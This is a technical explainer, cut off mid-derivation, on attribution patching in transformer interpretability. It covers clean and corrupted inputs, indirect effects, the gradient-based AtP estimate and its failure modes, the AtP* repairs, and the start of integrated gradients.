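# Attribution patching with integrated gradients on clean and corrupted inputs

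## Clean and corrupted inputs, and the effect of swapping one activation

Attribution patching estimates how much each internal part of a neural network contributes to a particular behaviour. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of machine learning research that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into algorithms a person can follow. The method is a faster substitute for activation patching, which measures the effect exactly. In activation patching, a researcher runs the network on one input, replaces a single internal value with the value that the same part takes on a slightly different input, and records how much the output changes.

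Most of this work concerns transformer language models such as GPT-2 small. These models split text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represent each token as a vector, and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Heads and MLPs add their outputs to a running sum called the residual stream, which later layers take as input. After the last layer, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. A forward pass is one complete calculation from input to output, and activations are the intermediate numbers. A node is any unit the researcher chooses to patch, such as one head's output or one neuron at one token position.

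Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, give a pair of inputs about as small as a pair can be. The clean input is "The teacher" and the corrupted input is "The teachers". English wants "is" after the singular and "are" after the plural, so they read off one number, the metric:

$$m(x) = \log P(\text{are} \mid x) - \log P(\text{is} \mid x)$$

A model that handles the grammar correctly gives a negative m on "The teacher" and a positive m on "The teachers". "The teachers" is called the corrupted input because it supplies the values that are swapped in, not because it contains an error. Some papers call it the patch input.

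### The indirect effect

To patch one node, run the model on "The teachers" and store the node's value, $a_{\text{corr}}$. Run it on "The teacher" and record m. Then run it on "The teacher" a second time, but when the calculation reaches the node, throw away the value just computed, write $a_{\text{corr}}$ in its place, and let the pass finish. The indirect effect of the node is the change in m:

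$$\text{IE} = m(x_{\text{clean}} \mid \text{do}(a = a_{\text{corr}})) - m(x_{\text{clean}})$$

The "do" marks a value that the experimenter has forced on the node.

The weights, the input tokens and every node that is not downstream of the patched one stay as they were in the clean run on "The teacher". The model recomputes everything downstream. The patched value changes the inputs to later heads and MLPs, which changes their outputs, so the indirect effect covers every path from the node to the output, including those through other components.

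Suppose, for example, that m is −3 on "The teacher" and +3 on "The teachers", and that patching one head raises m on the clean run to −1. The head's indirect effect is +2, a third of the total difference of 6. The effects of all the nodes need not add up to 6, because if one head passes the plural information to another, patching either one may produce the same +2.

Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, first published in 2001, illustrates the definition with a drug that causes headaches, which lead patients to take aspirin. To isolate the part of the drug's effect that runs through aspirin, an experimenter would withhold the drug but give the patient as much aspirin as he would have taken with it. Activation patching is the same experiment with the plural "s" in place of the drug and a neuron in place of the aspirin. Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis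 of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, ran it on subject-verb agreement. They kept "author" in the prompt and set one neuron at a time to the value it would have taken with "authors". They measured the relative change in the ratio P(are)/P(is) rather than the difference in its logarithm, IE. For a single prompt, either can be computed from the other, because the relative change equals $e^{\text{IE}} - 1$.

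### Choosing the pair and the metric

Three tasks recur in tests of the estimates.

- In indirect object identification (IOI), which comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and the metric is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".
- In Greater-Than, from Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, the model reads "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should continue with a number above 32, and the metric is the total probability of valid endings minus that of invalid ones.
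- Subject-verb agreement extends the teacher pair to longer sentences such as "The keys on the cabinet", and a common metric is the probability of verbs that agree with the subject minus the probability of verbs that do not.

Each task needs its own way of corrupting the input. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) replace the second "John" with a third name for indirect object identification (IOI), set the last two digits of the start year to 01 for Greater-Than, and switch the subject between singular and plural for subject-verb agreement.

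Patching only detects nodes that respond to the difference between the two inputs. "The teacher" and "The teachers" are both English noun phrases that call for a verb, so a head that only promotes verbs will take nearly the same value on each and score near zero. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend using this selectivity to study specific features. Swapping "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in" locates the nodes that handle the landmark, whereas swapping it with an Italian translation locates those that handle the language. This selectivity can also hide relevant nodes. When Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, corrupted only the second mention of the subject in IOI, they missed most of the three heads that copy the answer to the output. When they changed the first mention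 and the indirect object instead, almost every variant of the method found all three heads.

The two inputs should also have the same number of tokens, so that positions line up, and both should be text that the model handles normally. Researchers can instead add random noise to the vectors of the key tokens, which avoids the need to devise a counterpart. Zhang and Nanda found that, on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, the peak effect of the MLP layers was two to five times higher with noise than with a matched replacement. They suspect that noise disrupts the mechanism under study, and they offer some evidence from IOI sentences. On clean sentences, the copying heads gave an average of 0.58 of their attention to the correct name. A matched replacement preserved that pattern with the two names' roles exchanged, but under noise the heads split their attention, giving 0.26 to one name and 0.21 to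 the other.

A metric that compares two answers is better than the probability of one. In the teacher pair, m is a difference of log-probabilities, which equals the difference of the two logits because each log-probability is a logit minus the same normalising constant. Anything that raises the logits of "is" and "are" equally also cancels. Logits suit the architecture too, since components add their outputs into the residual stream and a component can contribute, say, +1 to a logit difference. The effect on a probability depends on the starting point. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit may raise the probability by one percentage point or by forty.

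Probability also can't fall below zero. When Zhang and Nanda used it as the metric in IOI, they missed a head known to work against the correct answer. They were patching into the corrupted run, where the correct name had a probability of only 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than that. They found the head when they used the logit difference instead.

Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the logit difference can make a patch that only damages the model look meaningful. If m is −3 on "The teacher" and a patch damages the model so much that it prefers neither verb, m rises to 0 and the node gets an effect of +3, even though it carries no information about grammatical number. Checking the two logits separately reveals the problem.

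### Patching in the other direction

The experiment can also run in reverse, replacing the node's value on "The teachers" with its value from "The teacher" and measuring how far m falls back toward "is". Heimersheim and Nanda call this denoising, and they call the corrupted-into-clean swap noising, although neither has to involve noise. Noising tests whether the node's clean value is necessary to maintain the clean behaviour, while denoising tests whether restoring that value is sufficient to bring the behaviour back.

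The choice of direction would not matter in a linear system. Pearl observes that the effect of a transition in such a system is proportional to the size of the change, so the reverse transition has an equal effect of opposite sign. Neural networks are not linear, and Heimersheim and Nanda use two logic gates to show how the choice can matter. Let nodes A and B both equal 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted input.

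| Output | Noising A (B stays at 1) | Denoising A (B stays at 0) |
|---|---|---|
| A AND B | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| A OR B | 1 → 1 | 0 → 1 |

Denoising A alone has no effect on the output if the output needs both A and B, because B is still corrupted, and noising A alone has no effect if either node is enough, because B is still clean. Patching one node at a time in only one direction will therefore miss A in one of these two circuits.

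GPT-2 small contains something close to the OR gate. Wang and colleagues knocked out all the heads that copy the correct name to the output in IOI, by replacing their outputs with averages. They expected the behaviour to collapse, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads, which they named Backup Name Mover Heads, copied the name instead. Under noising, this kind of backup makes an important head look unimportant, but the head usually still shows some effect because the backup tends to replace only part of its contribution.

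Noising and denoising can also give different results outside language models. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) reports both for a model that reads images and brightness measurements of galaxies. The corrupted input kept each galaxy's brightness measurements but used another galaxy's image, which lowered R², a standard score of predictive accuracy, from 0.931 to −0.127. Noising and denoising gave the same result for block 1 of the network but different results for later blocks, where noising any single block removed at most 3.6% of the gap between clean and corrupted performance.

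Whether a patch counts as noising or denoising depends partly on which input is labelled clean. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) notes in its protocol that denoising a pair twice, with each input serving once as the clean one, yields the same information as noising and denoising with the labels fixed. The labels still matter when reading results, because papers patch in different directions. Marks and colleagues patch corrupted values into the clean run, as in the definition of IE above, while Zhang and Nanda patch clean values into the corrupted run.

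Either way, the patched run mixes values from two inputs, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a value taken from one may be incompatible with the context of the other. The patched node holds the value for "The teachers" while its neighbours hold values for "The teacher", a combination that perhaps no ordinary sentence would produce. The indirect effect exactly measures what the model does in that state, but it doesn't show whether the state is a natural one.

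### Sparse-autoencoder features as nodes

Heads are coarse units, and single neurons rarely have a meaning that a person can name. Marks and colleagues therefore patch features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small auxiliary network that learns to rewrite an activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. For an activation vector x, the decomposition is

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i + b + \varepsilon(x)$$

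Each $v_i$ is a fixed direction of unit length that ideally represents something interpretable, such as "plural subject". The coefficient $f_i(x)$ is the strength of that feature on the input x, and it is zero for most features on most inputs. The vector b is a constant offset. The error term ε(x) is the part of the activation that the dictionary does not reconstruct.

Marks and colleagues trained their SAEs on Pythia-70M, a small open language model. Each SAE has 64 times as many directions as the activation has coordinates. Training penalised both the reconstruction error and the total size of the coefficients, and the second penalty pushes most coefficients to zero. The error terms still accounted for 1–15% of the variance in the activations, which is too much to discard, so they keep ε(x) as a separate node. Because the terms on the right add up to x exactly, writing the model in terms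 of features doesn't change its output.

Patching feature i on the teacher pair replaces $f_i$ from "The teacher" with $f_i$ from "The teachers" and leaves the other coefficients and the error term unchanged. This moves the activation vector along the direction $v_i$ by the difference between the two coefficients.

### Notation, gradients and the cost of exact patching

For any node, write the activation difference as

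$$\delta = a_{\text{corr}} - a_{\text{clean}}$$

and the straight path between the two values as

$$a(t) = a_{\text{clean}} + t\delta, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

At t = 0 the node has its clean value, and at t = 1 it has its corrupted value. If a neuron has an activation of 0.2 on "The teacher" and 1.0 on "The teachers", then δ is 0.8 and a(0.5) is 0.6, a value that neither input produces. Both a and δ are single numbers for a neuron or a feature coefficient, and vectors for a head's output or an SAE error term. The indirect effect is the difference in m between t = 0 and t = 1, with the input held at "The teacher".

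The gradient of m at a node, written $\nabla_a m$, is the rate at which m changes as the node's value changes. If the value is a single number, the gradient is the slope of a curve. With a slope of 0.5, raising a neuron's value by 0.01 raises m by about 0.005. If the value is a vector, the gradient is a list of slopes, one for each coordinate. A gradient describes the curve only near the point where it is computed, because the slope at 0.2 may differ from the slope at 0.6. Gradients take little compute because one backward pass, which applies the chain rule from the output back toward the input, produces the gradient at every node.

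Exact patching needs a separate forward pass for each node, and Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, say the compute it requires grows linearly with the number of components. That is manageable for the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, but much less so for edges, the connections between nodes. To patch an edge from node u to node v, a researcher swaps u's output only where it enters v and leaves u's other connections clean. Hanna and colleagues, in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small.

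The count follows from the architecture. With the 12 layers numbered from 0 to 11, a head in layer ℓ can read from 1 + 13ℓ sources: the token embedding, plus the 12 heads and one MLP of each earlier layer. Each head reads these sources through three inputs (query, key and value), which gives 31,320 edges over all heads. The MLPs, which also read from the heads of their own layer, add 1,014 edges, and the final output adds 157.

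One pair of inputs therefore requires more than 32,000 forward passes, and a dataset of 1,000 pairs, the size that Hanna and colleagues use for IOI, requires over 32 million. GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards, and larger models have more edges and need more compute for each pass. Using SAE features multiplies the number of nodes again. To avoid running all these passes, researchers use gradients to approximate their results.

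## The estimate from a single gradient, and where it fails

Attribution patching (AtP) replaces each patched forward pass with an extrapolation along a straight line. Take one node on the teacher pair, and let g(t) be the metric on "The teacher" when the experimenter forces the node to a(t):

$$g(t) = m(x_{\text{clean}} \mid \text{do}(a = a_{\text{clean}} + t\delta))$$

The indirect effect is g(1) − g(0). A Taylor series expresses the value of a smooth function at one point through its derivatives at another:

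$$g(1) = g(0) + g'(0) + \tfrac{1}{2}g''(0) + \dots$$

AtP keeps g′(0) and drops everything after it. By the chain rule, g′(0) is the activation difference times the gradient of m at the clean value, which gives the formula:

$$\text{IE} \approx \text{AtP} = \delta^{\top}\, \nabla_a m \,\big|_{a = a_{\text{clean}}}$$

For a single neuron, the estimate is the change in activation times the slope. If the neuron goes from 0.2 to 1.0 and the slope at 0.2 is 0.5, the estimate is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. For a vector, the estimate is the sum of these products over all coordinates. If a head's output changes by 0.3 in one coordinate and −0.1 in another, with slopes of 2 and 4, the estimate is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.

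The estimate is exact if g is a straight line. If g is curved, the error consists of the second-order and higher terms. Zhang and Wang predict the largest errors where the second-order term dominates, which they expect for Pythia-410M on IOI but not for GPT-2.

### Two forward passes and one backward pass

To score the teacher pair, a researcher runs the model on "The teachers" and then on "The teacher", storing every activation from both runs. One backward pass from m on the clean run then gives the gradient at every node. A node's score is the difference between its two stored activations, δ, multiplied by its gradient. This takes three passes in total, however many nodes there are.

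Exact patching can't share work in this way. Patching a head in layer 3 changes the activations downstream of it, and those changed activations can't be reused when patching a head in layer 5. AtP never patches the model. It needs gradients only at the clean run, and the backward pass has to compute the later gradients to get the earlier ones. The gradient at a node in layer 3 combines the gradients at the later nodes it feeds, each weighted by how strongly the layer-3 node affects it. Ordinary training performs the same calculation, but uses the gradients at the activations to compute the gradients at the weights.

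Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, estimates how much faster AtP is than exact patching on GPT-2 XL. The model has 1,200 attention heads, so patching each head separately at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so AtP needs the equivalent of about four forward passes, making it roughly 30,000 times faster. Nanda concedes that the comparison is somewhat unfair to exact patching, because a sensible researcher would patch whole layers first and split up only the important ones. Even that approach may require too many passes when the nodes are neurons. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron nodes for a prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model.

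The formula is older than its use in interpretability. Kramár and colleagues trace similar first-order estimates to work from 2016 and 2017 on pruning, or finding parts of a network that engineers can delete.

Because the estimate is linear, scores within a layer add up. The score of an attention layer's output is the sum of its heads' scores, and a head's score over the whole prompt is the sum of its scores at each position. Exact effects don't add up this way. Adding scores across layers doesn't give a joint effect, because part of a layer 7 head's effect may pass through a head in layer 8, and the sum would count that part twice.

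The same three passes can also be used to score edges. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) calls this edge attribution patching (EAP). For an edge from node u to node v, the estimate is the change in u's output times the gradient of m at v's input. The first factor depends only on u and the second only on v, so the number of passes does not grow with the number of edges, but each edge still needs a product of two vectors. Kramár and colleagues calculate that in Pythia-2.8B these products take more compute than obtaining the factors, even if each MLP layer is a single node.

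For a dataset of many pairs, both groups average the absolute values of the pairs' scores. Otherwise, a head that raises m by 1 on half the pairs and lowers it by 1 on the other half would get an average score of zero.

### Taking the gradient on the corrupted run

Nanda originally set the method up in the opposite direction. He patches clean values into the corrupted run, so he takes the backward pass on the corrupted run too:

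$$(a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corr}})^{\top}\, \nabla_a m(x_{\text{corr}}) \,\big|_{a = a_{\text{corr}}}$$

This differs from the slope of g at t = 1, where only one node has its corrupted value and every node that doesn't depend on it still has its value from "The teacher". On the corrupted run, every node has its value from "The teachers". Nanda's version therefore estimates the effect of denoising, whereas the gradient on the clean run estimates the effect of noising, which is the IE defined above.

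For the AND gate, AtP gives different estimates on the clean and corrupted runs because it approximates a different experiment on each. The gate's output is the product AB, so the slope with respect to A is B. Both nodes are 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. On the clean run, the slope is 1 and A changes by −1, so AtP gives −1, the exact effect of noising A. On the corrupted run, the slope is 0, so AtP gives 0, the exact effect of denoising A.

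The choice between noising and denoising may also affect accuracy. When Kramár and colleagues evaluated an improved version of AtP on IOI in Pythia-12B, it did notably worse for denoising than for noising, and they had no satisfactory explanation for the difference.

### Which components the early checks favoured

Nanda checked AtP against exact patching on IOI in GPT-2 small. His clean prompt was "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", and his corrupted prompt changed the second "John" to "Mary". AtP matched exact patching well for the outputs and internal parts of individual heads, and for the outputs of most layers. It did badly on the whole residual stream at a position and on the output of the first MLP, MLP0.

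He expected the residual stream to be easy near the final layer, where little calculation remains. He attributes the poor result to layer normalisation (LayerNorm), which rescales the residual vector to a standard length before each head or MLP uses it. A simplified version divides a vector v by its length, |v|. Lengthening v then doesn't change the output, so the slope along v is zero. A small change at right angles to v barely affects the length, so it passes through almost as if the normalisation were a fixed scaling.

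Kramár and colleagues analyse a toy model that only divides a vector by its length. Suppose the clean vector is (1, 0) and the corrupted vector is (0, 1), so that δ is (−1, 1). Both vectors have length 1, so the exact result of the patch is (0, 1). The gradient ignores the part of δ that lies along the clean vector, which is the −1, so AtP predicts (1, 1), adding the new information without removing the old. Replacing a whole residual vector can cause this kind of error, but a single head's output is usually small compared with the rest of the stream and nearly at right angles to it, as unrelated vectors in a high-dimensional space tend to be.

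Nanda suggested treating the length as a constant during the backward pass, which gives the correct answer, (0, 1), in the toy example. Kramár and colleagues calculate that the change helps when the two vectors have the same length or, with some exceptions, when they are more than 60 degrees apart. It mostly makes the estimate worse when they are close together, as they usually are for small nodes.

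If normalisation were the main problem, removing it from the model should make AtP more accurate. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the GPT-2 models while replacing each division by a varying number with division by a fixed one, layer by layer. The models lost little predictive accuracy, but AtP did not become significantly more accurate. A different technique, which estimates a head's direct contribution to the logits by treating the final normalisation as constant, saw its average error in GPT-2 small fall from 49% to zero. This shows that the nonlinearity had been removed, so Nanda's explanation is at best incomplete.

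He explains MLP0 separately. In GPT-2 small, this layer seems to extend the token embedding, with later layers reading its output where one would expect them to read the token itself. There are only about 50,000 possible tokens, and a point halfway between two of them may not represent anything meaningful. The gradient at one token is therefore a poor guide to the model's behavior at another.

AtP's estimates for whole-layer outputs have remained poor in larger tests. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle et al., 2025) compared AtP with exact patching on 100 IOI prompt pairs in eight models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2 and Gemma 2 families. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the Pearson correlation between the two methods was 0.006, where 1 is perfect linear agreement and 0 is none. A few badly misjudged nodes can greatly lower a Pearson correlation, so this figure may reflect a problem in one or two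 layers rather than in all of them.

Their alternative, relevance patching, keeps δ but changes the backward pass, treating the normalisation lengths, the attention weights and part of each activation function as constants. It needs the same three passes, and on the same MLP outputs it reached a correlation of 0.956. Relevance patching makes these changes together, so the improvement can't be credited to normalisation alone, and the result from Baroni and colleagues suggests that the other changes matter.

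Nanda also noticed that the linear estimate may sometimes be more useful than the exact one. When backup heads in GPT-2 small compensate for a patched head, exact patching understates the head's importance. But the compensation is highly nonlinear, so the slope at the start of the change will probably not reflect the same cancellation, and AtP will flag the head.

### A curve that flattens out

The slope at the clean end can be misleading, as Syed and colleagues showed by plotting m against t for an edge in a small model that completes Python docstrings. They chose the edge because AtP gave it an unusually high score. Moving the edge towards its corrupted value raised the metric steeply at first, but the slope fell as t increased, so the tangent at the clean end was well above the true value at t = 1.

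The made-up curve g(t) = g(0) + 0.8t − 0.4t² has the same shape. Its slope at t = 0 is 0.8, so AtP predicts an increase of 0.8, but the actual increase from t = 0 to t = 1 is 0.4. The other edges that Syed and colleagues singled out as outliers also had concave curves.

Across all the edges, the estimates agreed only weakly with the exact effects, with an R² of 0.27. The line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, from which they infer that AtP makes effects look about twice as large as they are, but this inference is doubtful. If the line is an ordinary least-squares fit, its slope equals the correlation times the ratio of the two standard deviations. The correlation is √0.27, or 0.52, so the ratio is about 1.02. In that case, the estimates and the exact effects were about equally spread out, and the slope was low because they disagreed about individual edges, not because the estimates were generally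 doubled. The concave curves do show overestimates, but for edges selected because their estimates were extreme.

### Missed nodes and saturated attention

An overestimate is often harmless, because AtP can serve as a filter. Kramár and colleagues rank all nodes by the size of their AtP scores and then patch them exactly, starting from the top. Overestimating a node wastes one forward pass, but a node whose score is too low may sit so far down the list that they never patch it. They therefore focus on these false negatives, which they studied in Pythia models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters, and identify two causes.

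One is saturation in attention. At each position, a head computes a query vector, which it compares with a key vector at every position up to that one. The comparison gives each position a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1. The head's output is the average of the value vectors at those positions, weighted by attention. If only one score s changes, its weight follows an S-shaped curve:

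$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}, \qquad \frac{dw}{ds} = w(1 - w)$$

Here s is measured relative to the other scores, so s = 0 gives a weight of one half. In the saturated regions, where the weight is near 0 or 1, the slope is close to zero.

Suppose a key's score is −6 on the clean run and patching raises it to +2. The attention weight rises from about 0.002 to 0.88, so the head now attends mostly to that token. But the slope at −6 is only 0.0025. AtP multiplies this by the score change of 8 and predicts an increase of 0.02, which is about 45 times too small. The error carries over to every estimate that depends on that attention.

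AtP instead overestimates the effect when the score starts in the steep region and ends in a flat one. If the score goes from 0 to 6, AtP predicts that the weight will increase by 1.5, which is impossible because the weight can't exceed 1. The true increase is about 0.5. Nanda had pointed out this asymmetry and considered the overestimate acceptable because a later check can catch it, the same reason Kramár and colleagues give.

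Their repair, the QK fix (for queries and keys), calculates the softmax exactly and linearises only what comes after it. To score a query, they combine the query from the corrupted run with the keys from the clean run, which gives the attention weights that a real patch would produce. They then multiply the change in the weights by the gradient of m at the weights:

$$\text{AtP}_{\text{QK}} = (w_{\text{patched}} - w_{\text{clean}})^{\top}\, \nabla_w m$$

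If the gradient with respect to the attention weight in the example is 2, the repaired estimate is 0.88 × 2 = 1.76, compared with 0.04 from plain AtP. Any curvature in the computation after the attention weights still causes errors.

Keys take more computation because every later position may attend to the same key. A prompt of T tokens has T keys, each key can alter the attention of up to T queries, and each query has up to T weights, so recomputing every weight for each patched key takes on the order of T³ operations. Kramár and colleagues reduce this to T² by using the fact that changing one score doesn't change the ratios among the other weights. Once the new weight on the patched key is known, the others can be rescaled by a common factor. For all queries and keys together, the fix takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

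The paper reports the gain in plots of ranks and search costs rather than as a single percentage. On a pair of prompts that ask which country Barcelona or Beijing is in, many of the attention nodes that plain AtP missed in Pythia-12B were queries and keys whose patches greatly changed the attention weights. The QK fix accounted for most of the improvement on these nodes.

MLP neurons can saturate too, since their activation functions have flat regions. Kramár and colleagues partly avoid this problem by patching a neuron's value after the activation function instead of before it. An exact patch gives the same result either way, but AtP has one fewer nonlinear step to approximate.

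### Effects that cancel

The other cause of false negatives is cancellation between paths. A node's output reaches the end of the model directly through the residual stream, and it also changes what later layers compute. Kramár and colleagues call these the direct and indirect effects. Their "indirect effect" is narrower than the IE used above, which includes both effects.

Suppose the direct path contributes +1.00 to m and the later layers contribute −0.90, for a total of 0.10. If AtP estimates the direct contribution correctly but overstates the later layers' contribution by 10%, it calculates 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01. That 10% error makes the total ten times too small, and the node drops far down the ranking.

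The proposed repair, GradDrop, breaks up the cancellation by blocking one layer at a time. For each of the model's L layers, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass with the gradient through that layer's output set to zero, as if the layer would not react to the patch. Writing ∇⁽ˡ⁾ for the gradient with layer l blocked, the new score is

$$\frac{1}{L-1} \sum_{l=1}^{L} \left| \delta^{\top} \nabla^{(l)}_a m \right|$$

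They divide by L − 1 because blocking the node's own layer removes its effect altogether, so only L − 1 terms are informative.

Suppose the model in the example has 12 layers and the whole −0.99 runs through one of them. Blocking that layer gives 1.00, blocking the node's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.01. The score is (1.00 + 10 × 0.01)/11 = 0.10. This matches the true effect only by coincidence, and in a model with 24 layers it would be about 0.05. GradDrop makes a hidden node more likely to be checked, but it doesn't measure the node's effect accurately.

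GradDrop takes L additional backward passes, or (L + 1)/2 if the implementation reuses intermediate results. It doesn't require repeating the forward passes, and it can be combined with the QK fix. For large models, the extra backward passes still add noticeable compute before the search for important nodes begins.

On the Barcelona–Beijing pair, GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of the worst-ranked important neurons in Pythia-12B. To check whether cancellation had caused the low ranks, Kramár and colleagues divided each neuron's direct effect by its total effect. A ratio well above 1 means that later layers cancel most of the neuron's direct effect. The ratios for the three neurons they highlight were 5.35, 12.2 and 0, while the median among neurons with any direct effect was 0.77. The first two ratios fit this explanation, but the third neuron has no direct effect to cancel. Its low score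 must have another cause, possibly cancellation between two paths through later layers, which GradDrop can also disrupt.

### How well the repaired method finds important nodes

Kramár and colleagues call AtP with both repairs $\text{AtP}^*$. They measure each method by the number of forward passes it takes to find and confirm the nodes with the largest true effects, including the compute used for the estimates. The alternatives were patching nodes one by one in random order, patching random subsets of nodes and averaging, and patching blocks of nodes and then searching the blocks with large effects. AtP beat all of them, and the repairs improved it further. On the single pairs, the search with $\text{AtP}^*$ took far fewer forward passes when they asked for only 90% of the top nodes, which shows that it missed only a small minority of them.

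Prompts that differ in one detail might be an easy case for AtP, since the patch disturbs one well-defined mechanism. A further test therefore used two unrelated passages of ordinary text, and AtP was only somewhat less effective.

The best variant depends on the number of pairs and the type of node. Whether a node's effects cancel tends to vary between pairs, so averaging over many pairs already removes much of the problem. Kramár and colleagues recommend both repairs for a single pair, the QK fix alone for attention nodes over many pairs, and plain AtP for neurons over many pairs. They suggest ordinary patching for entire layers, because there are fewer nodes to patch and the linear estimate is less trustworthy.

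Kramár and colleagues also offer a test for nodes that the ranking has missed. A researcher sets aside the top 1,024 nodes, say, and patches random subsets of the rest. For each remaining node, the test compares the average effect of the subsets that contain it with the average effect of those that don't. A statistical test on the difference gives an upper limit, at a chosen confidence level, on how large any missed effect could be. The limit holds only if the effects of nodes patched together roughly add up, because interactions between nodes bias the comparison. Small subsets reduce this bias, and Kramár and colleagues put each node in a subset with probability 1% or 3%.

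All of this evidence concerns ranking. Kramár and colleagues did not test how closely the sizes of the estimates match the exact effects or count false positives. Their results therefore give little support for treating AtP scores as measurements without checking them against the exact effects.

### A robot model in which AtP failed

The two methods can also disagree almost completely. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, October 2026) compared them in π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, two models that take camera images and a written instruction and produce a robot's movements. The clean inputs came from a benchmark of household-style manipulation tasks, and the corrupted inputs changed only the instruction. Some changes were slight, such as using a synonym. Others reversed a direction ("left" became "right"), named an object that wasn't in the scene, or deleted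 the instruction.

Their nodes were the outputs of the attention blocks in the part of each model that generates movements. The metric was the squared error between the model's predicted movement and a recorded demonstration. They took the gradient on the corrupted run, as Nanda had done. They computed AtP scores from 10,000 sampled steps and ran exact patching on a selection of layers. The table gives the correlations between the AtP scores and the exact patching results. Spearman's ρ compares only the order of the effects, and p is the probability of a correlation at least this strong if the two were unrelated.

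| Model | Pearson r | p | Spearman ρ | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 0.946 | 8.26 × 10⁻⁴⁹ | 0.972 | 2.48 × 10⁻⁶² |
| π0.5 | 0.089 | 0.490 | 0.097 | 0.448 |
| π0.5 without reversed directions | 0.097 | 0.486 | 0.251 | 0.067 |

In π0.5, AtP failed to identify the sizes of the effects or their order. Reversed directions were the worst case. In layers 2, 3, 5 and 14, AtP estimated effects between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while exact patching gave effects of roughly −0.05 to −0.35. The estimates had the wrong sign and were too small in magnitude by a factor of at least 38. Excluding the reversed directions somewhat improved the agreement on order but hardly changed the Pearson correlation.

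Wulff and Cangelosi suggest a threshold or saturation effect in those layers. They also observe that AtP underestimated the early layers most, which would fit nonlinearity building up over the layers between a node and the output. That can't be the whole explanation, because the movement generator in GR00T N1.7 has 32 layers and AtP worked well there. The models also differ in how language reaches the movement generator. GR00T N1.7 has dedicated layers that read from the language and vision model, whereas in π0.5 the two parts share their attention layers. Two models that also differ in other ways aren't enough to tell whether this matters. Because AtP can work well in one model and fail in another, good agreement in one doesn't remove the need for the exact check in the other.

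### Metrics with no slope on the clean run

With some metrics AtP fails on every node at once. One natural way to measure the effect of a patch is to ask how far it moves the model's whole output distribution, without singling out two answers. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the clean output distribution to the patched one:

$$D = \sum_y P_{\text{clean}}(y) \log \frac{P_{\text{clean}}(y)}{P_{\text{patched}}(y)}$$

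The sum runs over every token y in the vocabulary. D is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. On the clean run, before any patch, they are identical, so D is at its minimum. Because D is smooth, its gradient there is zero at every node. AtP multiplies each δ by this gradient, so it gives every node a score of zero, however large the node's true effect.

The same result follows from the gradient at the logits. The derivative of D with respect to the logit of token y is P_patched(y) − P_clean(y), which is zero for every token when nothing has been patched. The backward pass starts from these zeros, so the gradient at every earlier activation is also zero.

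Suppose "is" and "are" are the only possible next words, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 on "The teacher". A patch that makes them equally likely produces a divergence of about 0.37, so exact patching detects it easily. AtP gives zero for that patch, the same as for a patch that changes nothing.

This matters in practice because Conmy and colleagues had recommended KL divergence for ACDC, an earlier automated method for finding circuits that relies on exact patching. Syed and colleagues pointed out that AtP can't use KL divergence on the clean run, and switched to task-specific metrics such as the logit difference. The logit difference has no minimum at the clean run, so its gradient there is generally not zero.

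Keeping KL divergence requires taking the gradient somewhere other than at the node's clean value. Once the node has moved part of the way to its corrupted value, the output usually differs from the clean output and the gradient of D is no longer zero. Averaging gradients taken at several values of t can therefore give the node a nonzero score.

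## Averaging the gradient between the clean and corrupted values

The integrated-gradient estimate (IG) uses the average slope of the metric along the whole path instead of the slope at one end. In the earlier KL divergence example, "is" has probability 0.9 and "are" has probability 0.1 after "The teacher". If moving the node from its clean to its corrupted value shrinks the gap between the two logits at a constant rate until the words are equally likely, the slope of D with respect to t is 0 at t = 0, 0.33 at t = 0.5 and 0.88 at t = 1. The average slope over the path is 0.37, which equals the divergence that the patch produces. Hanna and colleagues count this as an advantage of IG over AtP, because KL divergence can serve as the metric for any task.

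The agreement follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus: the total change in a function between two points equals the integral of its slope between them. For the metric curve g,

$$g(1) - g(0) = \int_0^1 g'(t)\, dt$$

The left side is the indirect effect. On the right side, the chain rule gives the slope at each point of the path. Raising t by a small amount moves the node by δ times that amount, so g′(t) is δ times the gradient of m at a(t). Because δ is the same at every t, it can come outside the integral:

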